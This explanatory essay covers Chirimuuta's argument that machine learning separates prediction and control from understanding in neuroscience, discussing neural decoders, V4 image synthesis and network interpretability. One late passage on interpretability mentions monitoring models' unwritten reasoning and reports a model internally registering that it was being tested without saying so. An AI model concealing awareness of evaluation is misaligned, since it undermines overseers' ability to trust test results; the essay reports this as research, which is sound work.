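# Mazviita Chirimuuta on the engineering approach to neuroscience and the goal of control

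## Science as a joint pursuit of understanding and control

The philosopher of neuroscience Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that science has long pursued understanding and control of nature together, and that machine learning is now separating the two aims. Understanding means grasping how and why a system behaves as it does. Control means producing a chosen change in the system, and it usually relies on prediction, or correctly forecasting what nobody has yet observed. Neuroscience is her main case because neuroscientists can now predict the activity of some brain cells far better than they could twenty years ago, using models they find hard to understand.

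Chirimuuta did laboratory research before moving into philosophy, and earned a doctorate in vision science from Cambridge in 2004, according to LSE's *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!* (2025). She taught at Pittsburgh from 2011 to 2020 and is now Senior Lecturer in Philosophy at Edinburgh, according to the University of Edinburgh's staff page *Mazviita Chirimuuta*. She set out the argument in the *Synthese* paper *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020) and expanded it into a general account of science in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), an open-access book from MIT Press.

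### The basic terms

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces in a given time, usually a second. An encoding model is a mathematical function that predicts a neuron's response from a stimulus or an intended movement. Chirimuuta writes it as

neural response = f(external state)

where the external state might be a picture in front of the animal or the direction in which its arm is about to move. A decoder runs the other way: it is an algorithm that infers the stimulus or the intended movement from recorded neural activity. Engineers need decoders for brain-machine interfaces. In one application under development for rehabilitation, electrodes in the motor cortex record spikes, and a decoder turns the pattern into movements of a cursor or a robotic limb. Designers of such devices have drawn on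 encoding models, so a function that one scientist wrote down to explain what a neuron does could help another to build a machine.

An artificial neural network is a model made up of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training on data. Researchers use these networks because they can approximate any function that relates one set of data to another, including the function from images to spikes. In the cases that Chirimuuta studies in the 2020 paper, the units do not stand for biological neurons, despite the name. The function that training produces is spread across the connection strengths, of which there may be millions. Nobody has written this function out as an equation, and it is hard to tell what it is by looking at the connection strengths.

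### A brain too complex to know whole

The human brain has around 85 billion neurons and about as many other cells. Each neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, connects to roughly 10,000 other cells, and a single connection contains two or three thousand kinds of protein. As Chirimuuta points out, a grain of salt has more atoms than anyone could count, but it is easier to understand because the atoms are alike and sit in a regular array. Neurons differ from one another, change with experience and behave differently depending on what the cells around them are doing. When an animal sees the same picture twice, its neurons respond a little differently the second time. Experimenters normally treat these differences as noise and average them out. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, it is still not obvious how the neurons jointly produce each movement.

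Chirimuuta concludes that nobody can know the brain in its full complexity, and that neuroscientists work by simplifying it. She treats the brain as infinitely complex, a working assumption she defends as more realistic than hoping that it is approximately simple. Her argument requires only the weaker claim that any model a person can grasp leaves out most of the brain.

Chirimuuta describes three ways of simplifying. The first is mathematics, in which a modeller leaves out details or includes something known to be false, as geneticists do when they assume an infinitely large population. The second is reduction, studying part of a system in isolation, or the whole of it under very restricted conditions, in the hope that it behaves in much the same way outside the laboratory. The third is analogy with a simpler, human-made thing, and the most influential analogy in neuroscience has been with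 the computer.

Chirimuuta's own doctoral work relied on this kind of simplification. It drew on the theory that the early visual system acts as a bank of filters, each of which responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation. She modelled individual neurons as essentially linear filters and tested whether the models could predict how well people told apart pairs of nearly identical photographs. The results were mixed. She was puzzled that such drastically simplified neurons had any hope of summarising the responses of a whole visual system.

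Experiments simplify the brain as models do, though less obviously. Haueis (2026) singles out this point when summarising the book in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. In the classic studies of the visual cortex, experimenters anaesthetised the animal, which removed any effect of its own movements on its neurons, and then showed it small, plain patterns. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who argued in 2015 that neurons adapt to the statistics of the stimuli, so that simple stimuli can themselves produce simple responses. The recordings that a modeller receives are therefore already simpler than the brain activity of an animal moving about in the world. The HPS Podcast's *Mazviita Chirimuuta on Simplification in Neuroscience* uses the term "proxy systems" for such stand-ins, which range from anaesthetised cats to cerebral organoids, small clumps of neural tissue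 grown from stem cells.

Galileo thought scientists should look for simplicity because the book of nature is written in mathematics, which makes a simple theory more likely to be true. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that scientists prefer simple formulas because their minds are weak. Chirimuuta sides with Duhem. If nature is simple underneath, a successful simple model probably describes something that was already there, but if the simplicity comes from the scientist, the model's success shows only that someone has found a manageable version of a complicated thing.

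The philosopher Zoe Drayson, whose commentary Haueis summarises, objects to the step from complexity to doubts about truth. She argues that a scientific realist, who holds that good theories are approximately true of a world independent of us, can accept very convoluted theories so long as they provide knowledge of that world. This seems right, but scientists could not easily understand such a theory, and that difficulty is a problem for the pairing of understanding with control.

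### How two enterprises became one

Chirimuuta takes the history of that pairing from the historian Peter Dear's 2005 essay *What is the history of science the history of?* In the ancient Greco-Roman and medieval Christian worlds, natural philosophers tried to understand nature without intending to intervene in it. They expected the study to elevate their own minds. Practical arts such as medicine and agriculture were separate. Dear holds that natural philosophy and the practical arts merged in the early modern period into the hybrid that people now call science.

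Descartes illustrates the change. In 1637 he hoped for a physics through which people would know fire, water and air as distinctly as artisans know their crafts, and so become "the lords and masters of nature". To think this way, he had to drop the Aristotelian division between natural and artificial things. If a planet or an animal's body works on the same principles as a machine, whatever an engineer learns from machines also applies to it.

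Chirimuuta draws two lessons from this history. First, scientists who also aim at control will value knowledge that is simple and easy to pass on, because it is easier to use and build upon. Second, since people pursued understanding and control separately for many centuries, nothing in the nature of either pursuit guarantees that the two will stay together.

Many scientists give a different account of how understanding relates to use, which philosophers call the cascade model. In this model, scientists first do pure research for the sake of knowledge, and applications follow from it. Chirimuuta finds this model in the stated rationale for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme funded by the US government. Jorgenson and other prominent neuroscientists wrote in 2015 that the programme's long-term benefit would be a fuller understanding of how the brain produces thought and behaviour,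 and that this understanding would provide "an essential guide" to diagnosing and treating disorders.

Technology can come before the theory that explains it. Inventors built steam engines without a scientific theory of how they worked. In a treatise of 1824, Sadi Carnot examined the engines to find ways to improve them, and physicists built on his work to develop thermodynamics, which became a theory of energy in all things. Craftsmen had lenses by the thirteenth century, but theorists did not take them up until the sixteenth. In neuroscience, researchers discovered all the major classes of psychiatric drug by luck, and the drugs then prompted theories, including the hypothesis that links schizophrenia to the chemical messenger dopamine.

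These examples refute the cascade model as a general rule, but they do not show that pure research never comes first. Nor do they establish Chirimuuta's stronger claim that the aim of control shapes even research with no application in view. She bases that claim on how scientists construct what they study, by isolating the few causes that someone could use to change the outcome. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a blog post on the book, she applies the point to all the biological sciences and most of the physical ones, and allows that cosmology may be an exception.

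According to Haueis, the neuroscientist Ida Momennejad argues that ideas about control in neuroscience stem from philosophers such as Hobbes and Bentham. If so, philosophy contributed the wish to control as well as the wish to understand, and control cannot be credited to the crafts alone. Dear's account can probably accommodate this, since Hobbes and Bentham both wrote after the merger had begun.

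### Understanding what one has made

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico proposed the maxim *verum esse ipsum factum*, which his translator renders as "The intelligible is precisely what is made." Vico thought people could understand geometry and their own social world, both human creations, more fully than they could understand nature, which God had made.

Chirimuuta's version for neuroscience is "What I have not made, I do not understand." It deliberately alters the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand", which neuroscientists like to quote and usually take to mean that building a working copy of something is the test of having understood it. Chirimuuta means that neuroscientists understand the brain only through the stand-ins they have made, such as a cell recorded under controlled conditions or a mathematical model of its responses.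 She compares these objects to domesticated animals, which are both natural and artificial. How far this understanding extends to the brain in its natural state remains an open question.

Drayson objects here too, arguing that the goals that guide scientists while they acquire knowledge do not settle how we should interpret that knowledge. A model could be a human artefact, made for a practical purpose, and still give a true account of the part of the brain it describes. Vico's maxim is compatible with this, and it explains why understanding in neuroscience has depended on having something simpler than a brain to look at.

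The maxim also does not guarantee that people will understand everything they make. Chirimuuta concedes that even designers do not fully understand complex machines. She cites the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann, who predicted that the builders of automata would become as helpless before their own creations as people already are before complex natural phenomena. She thinks neuroscientists who work with large artificial neural networks have arguably reached that point.

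### Simple models and the engineering approach

For a long time, neuroscientists' models were simple enough to serve both understanding and control. With a basic linear model of a neuron in the visual system, for example, a scientist can tell without calculating that more light on the region that excites the cell will raise the predicted response. Being able to roughly foresee its behaviour makes the model intelligible, and working with it gives the scientist some understanding of the cell. The model's simplicity also helps with control, because it keeps only a few factors that matter for changing the outcome. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites the famous model by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, which captured the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables and a handful of parameters.

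Chirimuuta says that the success of such models should be surprising, given how complex the brain is. Until recently, simple linear or nearly linear functions predicted neurons' responses quite accurately in research on vision and movement, and she calls this a "co-alignment" of prediction and understanding. But they did so within a limited range of artificial conditions. Experimenters had simplified the brain's behaviour before anyone fitted a model to it, which partly explains why the two aims aligned. Once researchers turned to natural images and freer movement, the simple models did worse, and artificial neural networks became the best predictors but provided less understanding.

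In the preface to her book, Chirimuuta presents this as a break between two ways of doing science. The classical approach looks for "simple, intelligible principles" beneath nature's evident complexity, while the data-driven engineering approach aims at prediction and control and does not require them. She illustrates this with the dispute between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Peter Norvig over statistical models of language.

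Chirimuuta has reservations about both the classical and the engineering approaches. She regards the belief that nature is intelligible to human beings as an inheritance from theology, and the summary of a recent Royal Institute of Philosophy lecture, *Apocalyptic Technology*, describes it as an article of faith on which deep learning now casts doubt. But she finds the engineers "rather too happy" to give up the search for explanatory laws. She would rather draw a lesson of humility from the limits of the classical approach.

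Chirimuuta says her book aims to interpret neuroscience, not to reform it, but she concedes in the preface that a "prescriptive voice" often comes through. She asks what greater hubris there could be than to pursue interventions without even trying to understand what one is altering. A reader can reject that judgement and still accept her historical claim that the goals of understanding and control were joined at a particular time and can be separated again.

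## Why better predictions of neurons can bring less understanding

Chirimuuta argued in detail in 2020 that better predictions can bring less understanding, using models that predict how neurons respond to images or to intended movements. She argues that scientists gain understanding from such a model only if it is intelligible to them. The features that make the older models intelligible also keep them inaccurate, and the artificial neural networks that predict best lack those features. She concludes that models of this kind are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both".

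### What makes a model intelligible

Chirimuuta judges whether a model is intelligible by whether scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. She takes this test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who took the idea from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. De Regt and his co-author Dennis Dieks contrast an intelligible theory with an oracle that predicts every observation correctly but gives no indication of how it does so. They would not count the oracle as a scientific theory, because nobody could develop a feeling for what it implies in a new situation. Whether a theory passes the test depends on the skills and background knowledge of the people using it, so a model that baffles one generation could be intelligible to the next. Chirimuuta applies the test to the best-informed experts, including the people who built the model.

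Chirimuuta identifies four sources of intelligibility in the older models. Visualisability means the model comes with a picture, such as a wiring diagram of the connections that could produce the neuron's response, which also gives experimenters something to look for in the tissue. Theoretical articulation means the model's assumptions about what the neurons encode are explicit, so a user knows when to expect a strong response. Linearity means the output changes in proportion to the input. Functional transparency is the philosopher Kathleen Creel's term for being able to know the algorithm a program carries out. Chirimuuta applies it to the function a trained model computes.

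These features support one another. If a modeller assumes that a cell adds up the light falling on a region, the model will be linear and easy to draw. A nonlinear model's behaviour is harder to foresee, but a modeller can still foresee it if the function is explicit, which it isn't in a large trained network.

### Three generations of motor decoders

The motor cortex helps to control voluntary movement, and neuroscientists still disagree about what its neurons encode. For nearly three decades they nevertheless decoded its activity with a very simple method, the population vector algorithm, which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1986. It rests on a rule about single neurons, which Mazzetti, Sarti and Citti (2023), in *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, write in this form:

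firing rate = b + k cos(θ − p)

Here θ is the direction of the movement, p is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average firing rate, and k is how far the rate rises above b for movements in direction p. The neuron fires fastest for movements in direction p, at its average rate for movements at right angles to p, and slowest for movements in the opposite direction. Neuroscientists call this cosine tuning.

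To decode a movement, the algorithm subtracts b from each neuron's current rate and divides the result by k. It uses the answer as the length of an arrow pointing in the neuron's preferred direction, or in the opposite direction if the answer is negative. It then adds the arrows to get the predicted movement.

Suppose that four neurons share the same k, which then affects only the length of the total and not its direction:

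| Preferred direction | Spikes per second relative to baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Down | +20 | 20 down |
| Up | −20 | 20 down |
| Left | +5 | 5 left |
| Right | −5 | 5 left |

The sum is 40 down and 10 left, a movement about 14 degrees to the left of straight down. Before doing any arithmetic, a user can see roughly where the movement will go and that faster firing from the left-preferring neuron would turn it further left. The algorithm therefore easily passes de Regt's test.

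The algorithm also falsely assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine rule and that the motor cortex represents all directions equally. The second assumption matters because an uneven sample distorts the sum. If the electrodes had picked up two left-preferring and two right-preferring neurons, each behaving as in the table, the same movement would come out as 40 down and 20 left, or about 27 degrees off vertical. Koyama and colleagues found in 2010 that this bias does little harm when someone steers a device in real time, because the user compensates for it. Chirimuuta calls the algorithm "representationally inaccurate but surprisingly useful".

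The population vector stayed in use after better decoders appeared because it was easy to interpret. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* (2016) used it largely because it made changes in the neurons' tuning easy to measure. The researchers acknowledged that other groups had reported smoother control with other decoders, but they found changes in tuning harder to decipher with those.

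One of those alternatives was the Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues introduced to brain-machine interfaces in 2006. Recordings are noisy, and a decoder that follows every fluctuation makes the cursor jitter. A Kalman filter predicts the movement from its course so far, then corrects the prediction as new spikes arrive, so a burst of noise has less effect. It still models the relationship between neural activity and movement as linear. When Chirimuuta wrote, human trials of implanted devices used this kind of decoder.

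Krishna Shenoy's group instead used recurrent neural networks, which have feedback loops through which earlier activity influences later output. The researchers trained a network on recordings paired with movements, without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. In 2012 Sussillo and colleagues showed that users reached targets sooner with such a network than with a Kalman filter. In 2016 they found that a network gave faster, more accurate control than the best Kalman filter then available and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. The network could learn from months of varied recordings, which a linear decoder would fit poorly.

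Sussillo and colleagues defended the network as more realistic, since the relationship between motor cortex and arm movement is probably nonlinear. Chirimuuta finds this ironic, because the added realism does not produce a better account of the motor cortex that people can understand. If the four firing rates in the table were fed into a trained network, it would not assign each neuron a preferred direction, and more firing from one neuron would not necessarily mean more movement to the left. The effect of one neuron's rate can depend on the rates of the others and on what happened a moment earlier, so the user has to run the network to find out what it predicts.

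Chirimuuta noted in 2020 that network decoders had not yet proved themselves for everyday use by patients, partly because they needed too much computing power for a compact device. This is no longer true for speech. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) describes a man with motor neurone disease whose implant turned attempted speech into text with 97.5% of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A recurrent network converted his neural activity into probabilities for speech sounds, and language models chose the words. In *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar and colleagues, 2025), a network produced an audible voice directly from the same man's neural activity. These results strengthen the part of her argument about prediction, and a patient who regains speech this way has little reason to mind that nobody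 can write down the decoder's function.

### From bars of light to natural scenes

Research on vision followed the same pattern. The early models described retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, and "simple cells" in the primary visual cortex. In these models, each cell adds up the light in the excitatory and inhibitory parts of its region of the visual field, and a nonlinear step then converts the total into a firing rate. Such linear-nonlinear models predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail with photographs.

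Modellers then added the effects that neurons have on one another. In David Heeger's 1992 normalisation model, a cell's response depends partly on inhibition from cells with other preferences, and Heeger could still draw the whole model as a circuit. Pillow and colleagues added interactions between neurons to a model of the retina in 2008. Both models remained simple enough to follow, but they still predicted responses to natural scenes poorly.

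Convolutional neural networks, the type behind the breakthroughs in computer object recognition, did much better. McIntosh and colleagues (2016) trained one on the responses of retinal ganglion cells to 25 minutes of moving images, which were either natural scenes or white noise, like the snow on an untuned television. The network predicted responses to images it had not been trained on. Even when trained only on white noise, it made fairly good predictions for natural scenes, which earlier models could not do. A network trained by Cadena and colleagues (2019) then predicted responses in the primary visual cortex better than the best of the older models. They wrote that deep learning had made it possible to "learn" much more complex models of neural responses. Chirimuuta asks who is learning, since the function never becomes explicit to the people who trained the network. The neuroscientist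 Adrienne Fairhall, whose earlier work fitted simpler models, told an interviewer that with the new methods "maybe you're giving up an intuition about what's going on".

### What the networks explain

Chirimuuta grants that the networks explain something. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation shows why an event was to be expected, and by that standard the networks are very successful. They can also predict how a neuron would have responded to a different picture. But they do not explain why the neuron computes this function rather than another. In some older models of vision, the function could be explained as an efficient way to encode natural images, given their statistics. Researchers cannot test a function against such a principle while it is hidden inside a network.

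An opaque network can still help researchers build an intelligible model. In *The Roles of Supervised Machine Learning in Systems Neuroscience*, Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2019) distinguish engineering problems, where only an accurate output matters, from the use of networks as benchmarks. If a network predicts a neuron much better than the population vector does, the gap measures how much the simple model is missing. They also recommend machine learning for finding which variables matter, because a simple model can hide a relationship. In their example, a straight line fitted to data that follow a cosine can have a slope of zero even though one variable fully determines the other.

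In the 2020 paper, Chirimuuta also assumes that the better a model predicts a neuron's responses, the more accurately it represents the neuron's own computation. She criticises this literal interpretation elsewhere. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) give a reason for caution even if one accepts it. They argue that the success of a single encoding or decoding model only weakly constrains theory, and that researchers need to compare many models. Two networks could predict a neuron's responses about equally well but compute their predictions differently.

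In neuroscience, Chirimuuta applies the trade-off to networks that serve only to fit functions. She does not extend it to networks meant to resemble the brain's anatomy, such as those whose successive layers James DiCarlo's group at MIT compares with successive visual areas. She does apply it to some of that group's encoding models of single neurons. Outside neuroscience, she expects the same trade-off wherever a system has complex nonlinear dependencies and scientists need predictions that hold beyond controlled conditions, as in much medical research. She accepts that elsewhere in science one model can be both accurate and intelligible.

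### Whether the trade-off is permanent

Chirimuuta accepts that methods for reverse-engineering trained networks may make them more intelligible. She thinks it possible, though unlikely, that someone will find a way to extract the whole function. Even then, she argues, the equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models. A neuroscientist would get little sense from it of how changing one variable affects the result, and could not easily turn it into a circuit diagram.

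Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that accurate models may be harder to understand. They deny that this makes the models worse sources of understanding, because scientists want to understand the brain and the model is only a means to that. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to predict a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model just adds two predictors together, so he understands it perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has five predictors with different weights. She ignores one of them and sometimes mixes up the weights, but still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better.

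The example is less convincing than the distinction behind it. Alice can state her model's formula, a short weighted sum that would count as intelligible by de Regt's test. The users of a trained network have no formula that could be even partly right. Crook and Kästner also count better prediction and greater control as signs of understanding, so Alice's advantage follows partly from their definition.

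Their case from visual neuroscience is stronger. Willeke and colleagues (2023) used deep networks to synthesise images that would excite neurons in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex as strongly as possible. They found groups of neurons selective for eye-like shapes, fur patterns, grids and curves. They also noticed similar units in InceptionV1, a network built to classify photographs. They proposed using such networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to colour boundaries, which experimenters could then test in animals. The researchers learned something qualitative about the neurons without having to read the networks' equations. This counts against Chirimuuta's closing claim that progress in prediction will not bring progress in understanding the brain, but it does not affect her comparison between the models.

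Crook and Kästner admit that their programme depends on whether researchers can interpret trained networks. Their main evidence is a study of InceptionV1 in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined the part that detects curves. That part has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences and rebuild it by hand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that this was no exception. With ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, he finds 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In preliminary audits of a language model, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of units have one main job.

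Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short verbal descriptions of a language model's units are useful for prediction. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a unit with a simulation of its strong activations, based on the description, they recovered 73% of the lost performance that such a repair could restore. This comes close to meeting de Regt's test for a single unit, since someone who reads the description knows roughly when the unit will respond. It still falls short of foreseeing what the whole network will do.

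Tests of this kind are necessary because a convincing explanation can be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods give plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random connection strengths. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to human emotions.

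Some leading research groups have meanwhile given up complete explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons are urgent and practical, including the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to monitor reasoning that models do not write down, so the shift is only weak evidence that a full account is out of reach.

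One of the newer tools can describe a network's state at one moment without identifying the function that produced it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn a network's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. Anthropic's researchers used the method to find cases where a model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its answers did not mention this.

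This work concerns networks that handle language or classify images, and a network fitted to spikes from the motor cortex may be harder or easier to interpret. Still, it weakens Chirimuuta's case that such networks will always be hard to understand. She imagined a scientist facing one enormous equation, while interpretability researchers break a network into parts and describe the parts in words. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues add in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that scientists who work with deep networks every day will probably find them less mysterious than outsiders do. Chirimuuta's comparative claim, that the networks will always be harder to understand than a model with a handful of terms, is easier to defend.

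### Whether a false model can give understanding

On this argument, the simple models provide understanding even though they misdescribe the neurons. Philosophers who hold a factive view of understanding object that a false model cannot do this, because understanding something requires true or approximately true beliefs about it. Chirimuuta replies that understanding is non-factive, meaning that it can come from models that simplify and distort, as any model of the brain must if people are to grasp it. She points out that researchers kept using the population vector after experiments had contradicted its assumptions. She calls such models "true enough" for certain purposes, a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

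Defenders of the factive view can explain much of this by saying that the understanding comes from the part of the model that is right. Mazzetti and colleagues note that direction accounts for much of the variation in neurons' firing in experiments where an animal reaches outwards from a central point. The review *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* (2025) describes a similar result for the wrist and fingers, with 132 of 176 neurons in one analysis tuned to particular directions of movement. Someone who uses the population vector therefore knows that many of these neurons fire more for some directions than for others, and can treat the exact cosine as a convenience.

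It is less clear how much of the model is right. Mazzetti and colleagues also review evidence that motor neurons' activity varies with position, speed, force and muscle tension, and that a neuron's preferred direction can change during a single movement. The title of a 2016 study states a more radical conclusion: *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*. If so, the population vector gives its users a clear picture that is not the best explanation of what the neurons do. Defenders of a non-factive account then need to explain how understanding differs from having a clear but wrong picture, and the population vector's usefulness for decoding does not explain the difference.

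Chirimuuta leaves further objections to later work and concludes only that the link between how accurate a model is and how comprehensible it makes nature is "contingent at best". A strict factivist could accept her comparison of the models and still reject the trade-off as she describes it. If the simple models never gave much understanding of the neurons, neuroscientists who replaced them with networks lost a convenient way of thinking but little understanding.

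## Whether controlling the brain counts as understanding it

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an artificial neural network to design images that excited chosen neurons in monkeys' visual cortex more strongly than natural images did. Critics had asked whether such networks provide any understanding of vision. The researchers replied in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* that such control is "a practical test of useful, causal 'understanding'". Chirimuuta objects that this changes the meaning of "understanding".

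### Driving neurons with designed images

The experiment concerned area V4, roughly midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the researchers first trained a network to name the main object in each of more than a million images. They then showed the same images to the animals and to the network, and matched each recorded neuron to a part of the network by comparing their responses, 5 to 40 neurons at a time. The network could then predict how a neuron would respond to a picture the animal had never seen.

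The researchers then worked backwards from the response they wanted to an image that should produce it. Such methods typically start with visual noise and calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response. They make the changes that raise it, then repeat this many times. The finished pictures did not resemble natural objects. When the animals saw them, the target neurons were on average about 40% more active than for natural images. The researchers also tried the harder task of exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and largely succeeded for most of the neurons they tested.

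The model predicted how strongly the neurons would respond to its own images much less accurately than it did for natural images, at about 54% compared with nearly 90%, according to MIT News. The researchers could still push a neuron beyond its usual range because they only needed to know which changes would raise its activity, not by exactly how much. But their success in controlling the neurons might suggest that they knew more about what their images would do than they did.

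DiCarlo's group has since moved on to the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the same pathway, using much subtler images. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded responses to natural photographs on one day and fitted a model overnight. They used it to alter other photographs in ways almost invisible to the human eye, and showed these to the monkeys the next day. One recording site, which picked up several neurons at once, produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The other six sites changed little. In another test, they produced a pattern of activity that formed a recognisable MIT logo when plotted.

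The model was fairly good at ranking which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but it generally overestimated the size of the effects. Although the altered images act through the eyes, the researchers still needed electrodes in each monkey's brain to fit the model.

### A test or a new definition

DiCarlo gave MIT News a different answer to the critics: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". This answer sets aside the question of understanding, whereas the paper treats control as a form of understanding. Chirimuuta objects to the paper's view that a neural system is understood if someone can control it, even if nobody grasps how it works.

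Chirimuuta agrees that the designed images gave more control over V4 than any earlier way of choosing stimuli. But she sees no gain in understanding, in any traditional sense, what the neurons respond to. Normally an experimenter chooses the stimuli and a theorist writes the encoding model. Here the network did both jobs, and she considers the study her best example of automated science.

The researchers could reply that a test of something need not define it. An exam can test a student's knowledge of chemistry without defining what that knowledge is, and they did put "understanding" in quotation marks. On this milder reading, successful control is evidence of understanding the neurons, but it is weak evidence because people often control things they do not understand, as the history of psychiatric drugs shows.

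The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf offers a way to value such models without claiming that they provide understanding. In *The Predictive Turn in Neuroscience* (2022), he treats predictive models as technological devices that help people make decisions, and that are good if they are adequate for their purpose. Their adequacy depends on both the research and the wider social setting in which people use them. By this standard, a model of V4 could be good for steering neurons in a laboratory and bad for treating patients, whether or not it explains V4.

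### Three futures for neuroscience

Chirimuuta discusses the V4 experiment as part of a larger question about how machine learning will change neuroscience. She describes three possible futures. Neuroscientists could make predictions without gaining understanding, try to understand different things, or redefine understanding as prediction and control.

If the two aims separate, and science is the hybrid that Dear describes, then science can go only as far as people can understand its models. Technology could go further without that understanding. Chirimuuta suggests that the great successes of the last few centuries may be partly a coincidence, because scientists worked on the few things simple enough for people both to understand and to predict. She compares these things to a quarry that may be running out.

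Some neuroscientists already recommend a similar approach. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argued in 2020 that their colleagues should stop hoping for a simple model that extrapolates from a few controlled experiments to everyday life. They proposed recording far more data in natural conditions and fitting it with very flexible networks, without trying to write down the principles that generated it.

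Chirimuuta quotes the biologist Carl Woese, who warned that a society is in danger if it lets biology become an engineering discipline, "changing the living world without trying to understand it". She also grants a reason not to panic, since psychiatric drugs were discovered by chance and the theories came later. Neuroscientists might likewise treat a successful network as an invention for theorists to explain later.

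The history of the drugs is only partly reassuring, because Woese worried about people who do not try to understand, and in this case researchers did try. The V4 experiment also shows a practical danger, since the model's predictions were much less accurate for the images designed to have unusually strong effects. Bashivan told MIT News that similar models might one day help to treat disorders such as depression by driving neurons involved in emotion. Anyone attempting this would need to know where the model's predictions fail, and a theory of why the neurons respond as they do would help.

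#### Understanding something else

Neuroscientists could instead keep the aim of understanding the brain but give up on explaining its computations. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording recommend this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). They argue that people can understand a network only through a compact description. A network that recognises objects well has millions of parameters, and they doubt that anyone could shrink it to a size people can grasp without ruining its performance. Even 100,000 parameters would be too many to grasp. Yet the program that builds a leading image classifier takes fewer than 100 lines of code. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should look for simplicity in the brain's anatomy and in the rules that change its connections.

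They also reject a common comparison with physics, for much the same reason that Chirimuuta finds a brain harder to understand than a grain of salt. Physicists can average over the atoms of a gas, but a neuron's behaviour may depend on experiences as far back as the animal's birth. A theory that averages over such details could leave out what makes the brain work.

Chirimuuta shares their doubts about compact descriptions of the brain's computations but is not convinced by their proposal to study learning rules instead. Learning rules are easy to understand in an artificial network because engineers wrote them. Animals learn and act at the same time, and she sees no reason to expect their learning to be easier to understand than anything else their brains do.

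Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, part 2* (2024), propose explaining networks by their function, much as evolutionary biologists explain a trait by the problem it solves. They accept that a compact description of a network's processing may not exist, but they think people can still understand why the network has the form it does. Their "contravariance principle" is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If recognising objects is hard enough, a trained network and a monkey's visual system should do it in similar ways, and the demands of the task will help explain both. Cao and Yamins therefore want experimenters to use realistic tasks, since an easy task can have many solutions that the brain doesn't use.

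It is uncertain whether real tasks are that restrictive. Sinz and colleagues argued in 2019 that a very large group of networks could probably learn to classify a standard set of photographs, using vastly different strategies. Chirimuuta adds that animals often find simplified laboratory tasks hard because the tasks are unnatural. She thinks it remains to be seen whether proposals like these will succeed.

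#### Redefining understanding

Chirimuuta shows that empiricist philosophers have long treated prediction and control as understanding. Hempel wrote that we understand an event by showing that it was to be expected, which was his standard of explanation. Twentieth-century empiricists distrusted accounts of understanding that relied on people's feelings or mental states, because such accounts seemed to make science subjective.

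She traces the idea further back, to the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. Mach thought that scientific concepts were tools for prediction, and that science advanced by ridding itself of metaphysics. He described its task as presenting the facts as completely as possible "with the least possible expenditure of thought", and welcomed the idea of machines taking over tedious calculation. A network that turns a huge set of recordings into predictions seems to be what he wanted. Chirimuuta points out the paradox that science would then become more thoughtless as it progressed. She also warns that this is only one strand of Mach's philosophy, and that presenting it alone comes close to caricaturing him.

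Hempel's account does not fully fit this future either, because in it people derive the event from laws and particular circumstances, and a trained network does not provide any laws. Someone who trusts the network's forecast knows what to expect but cannot say which law explains it. To count the V4 model as understanding, a scientist would have to be more of an instrumentalist than Hempel was in that passage.

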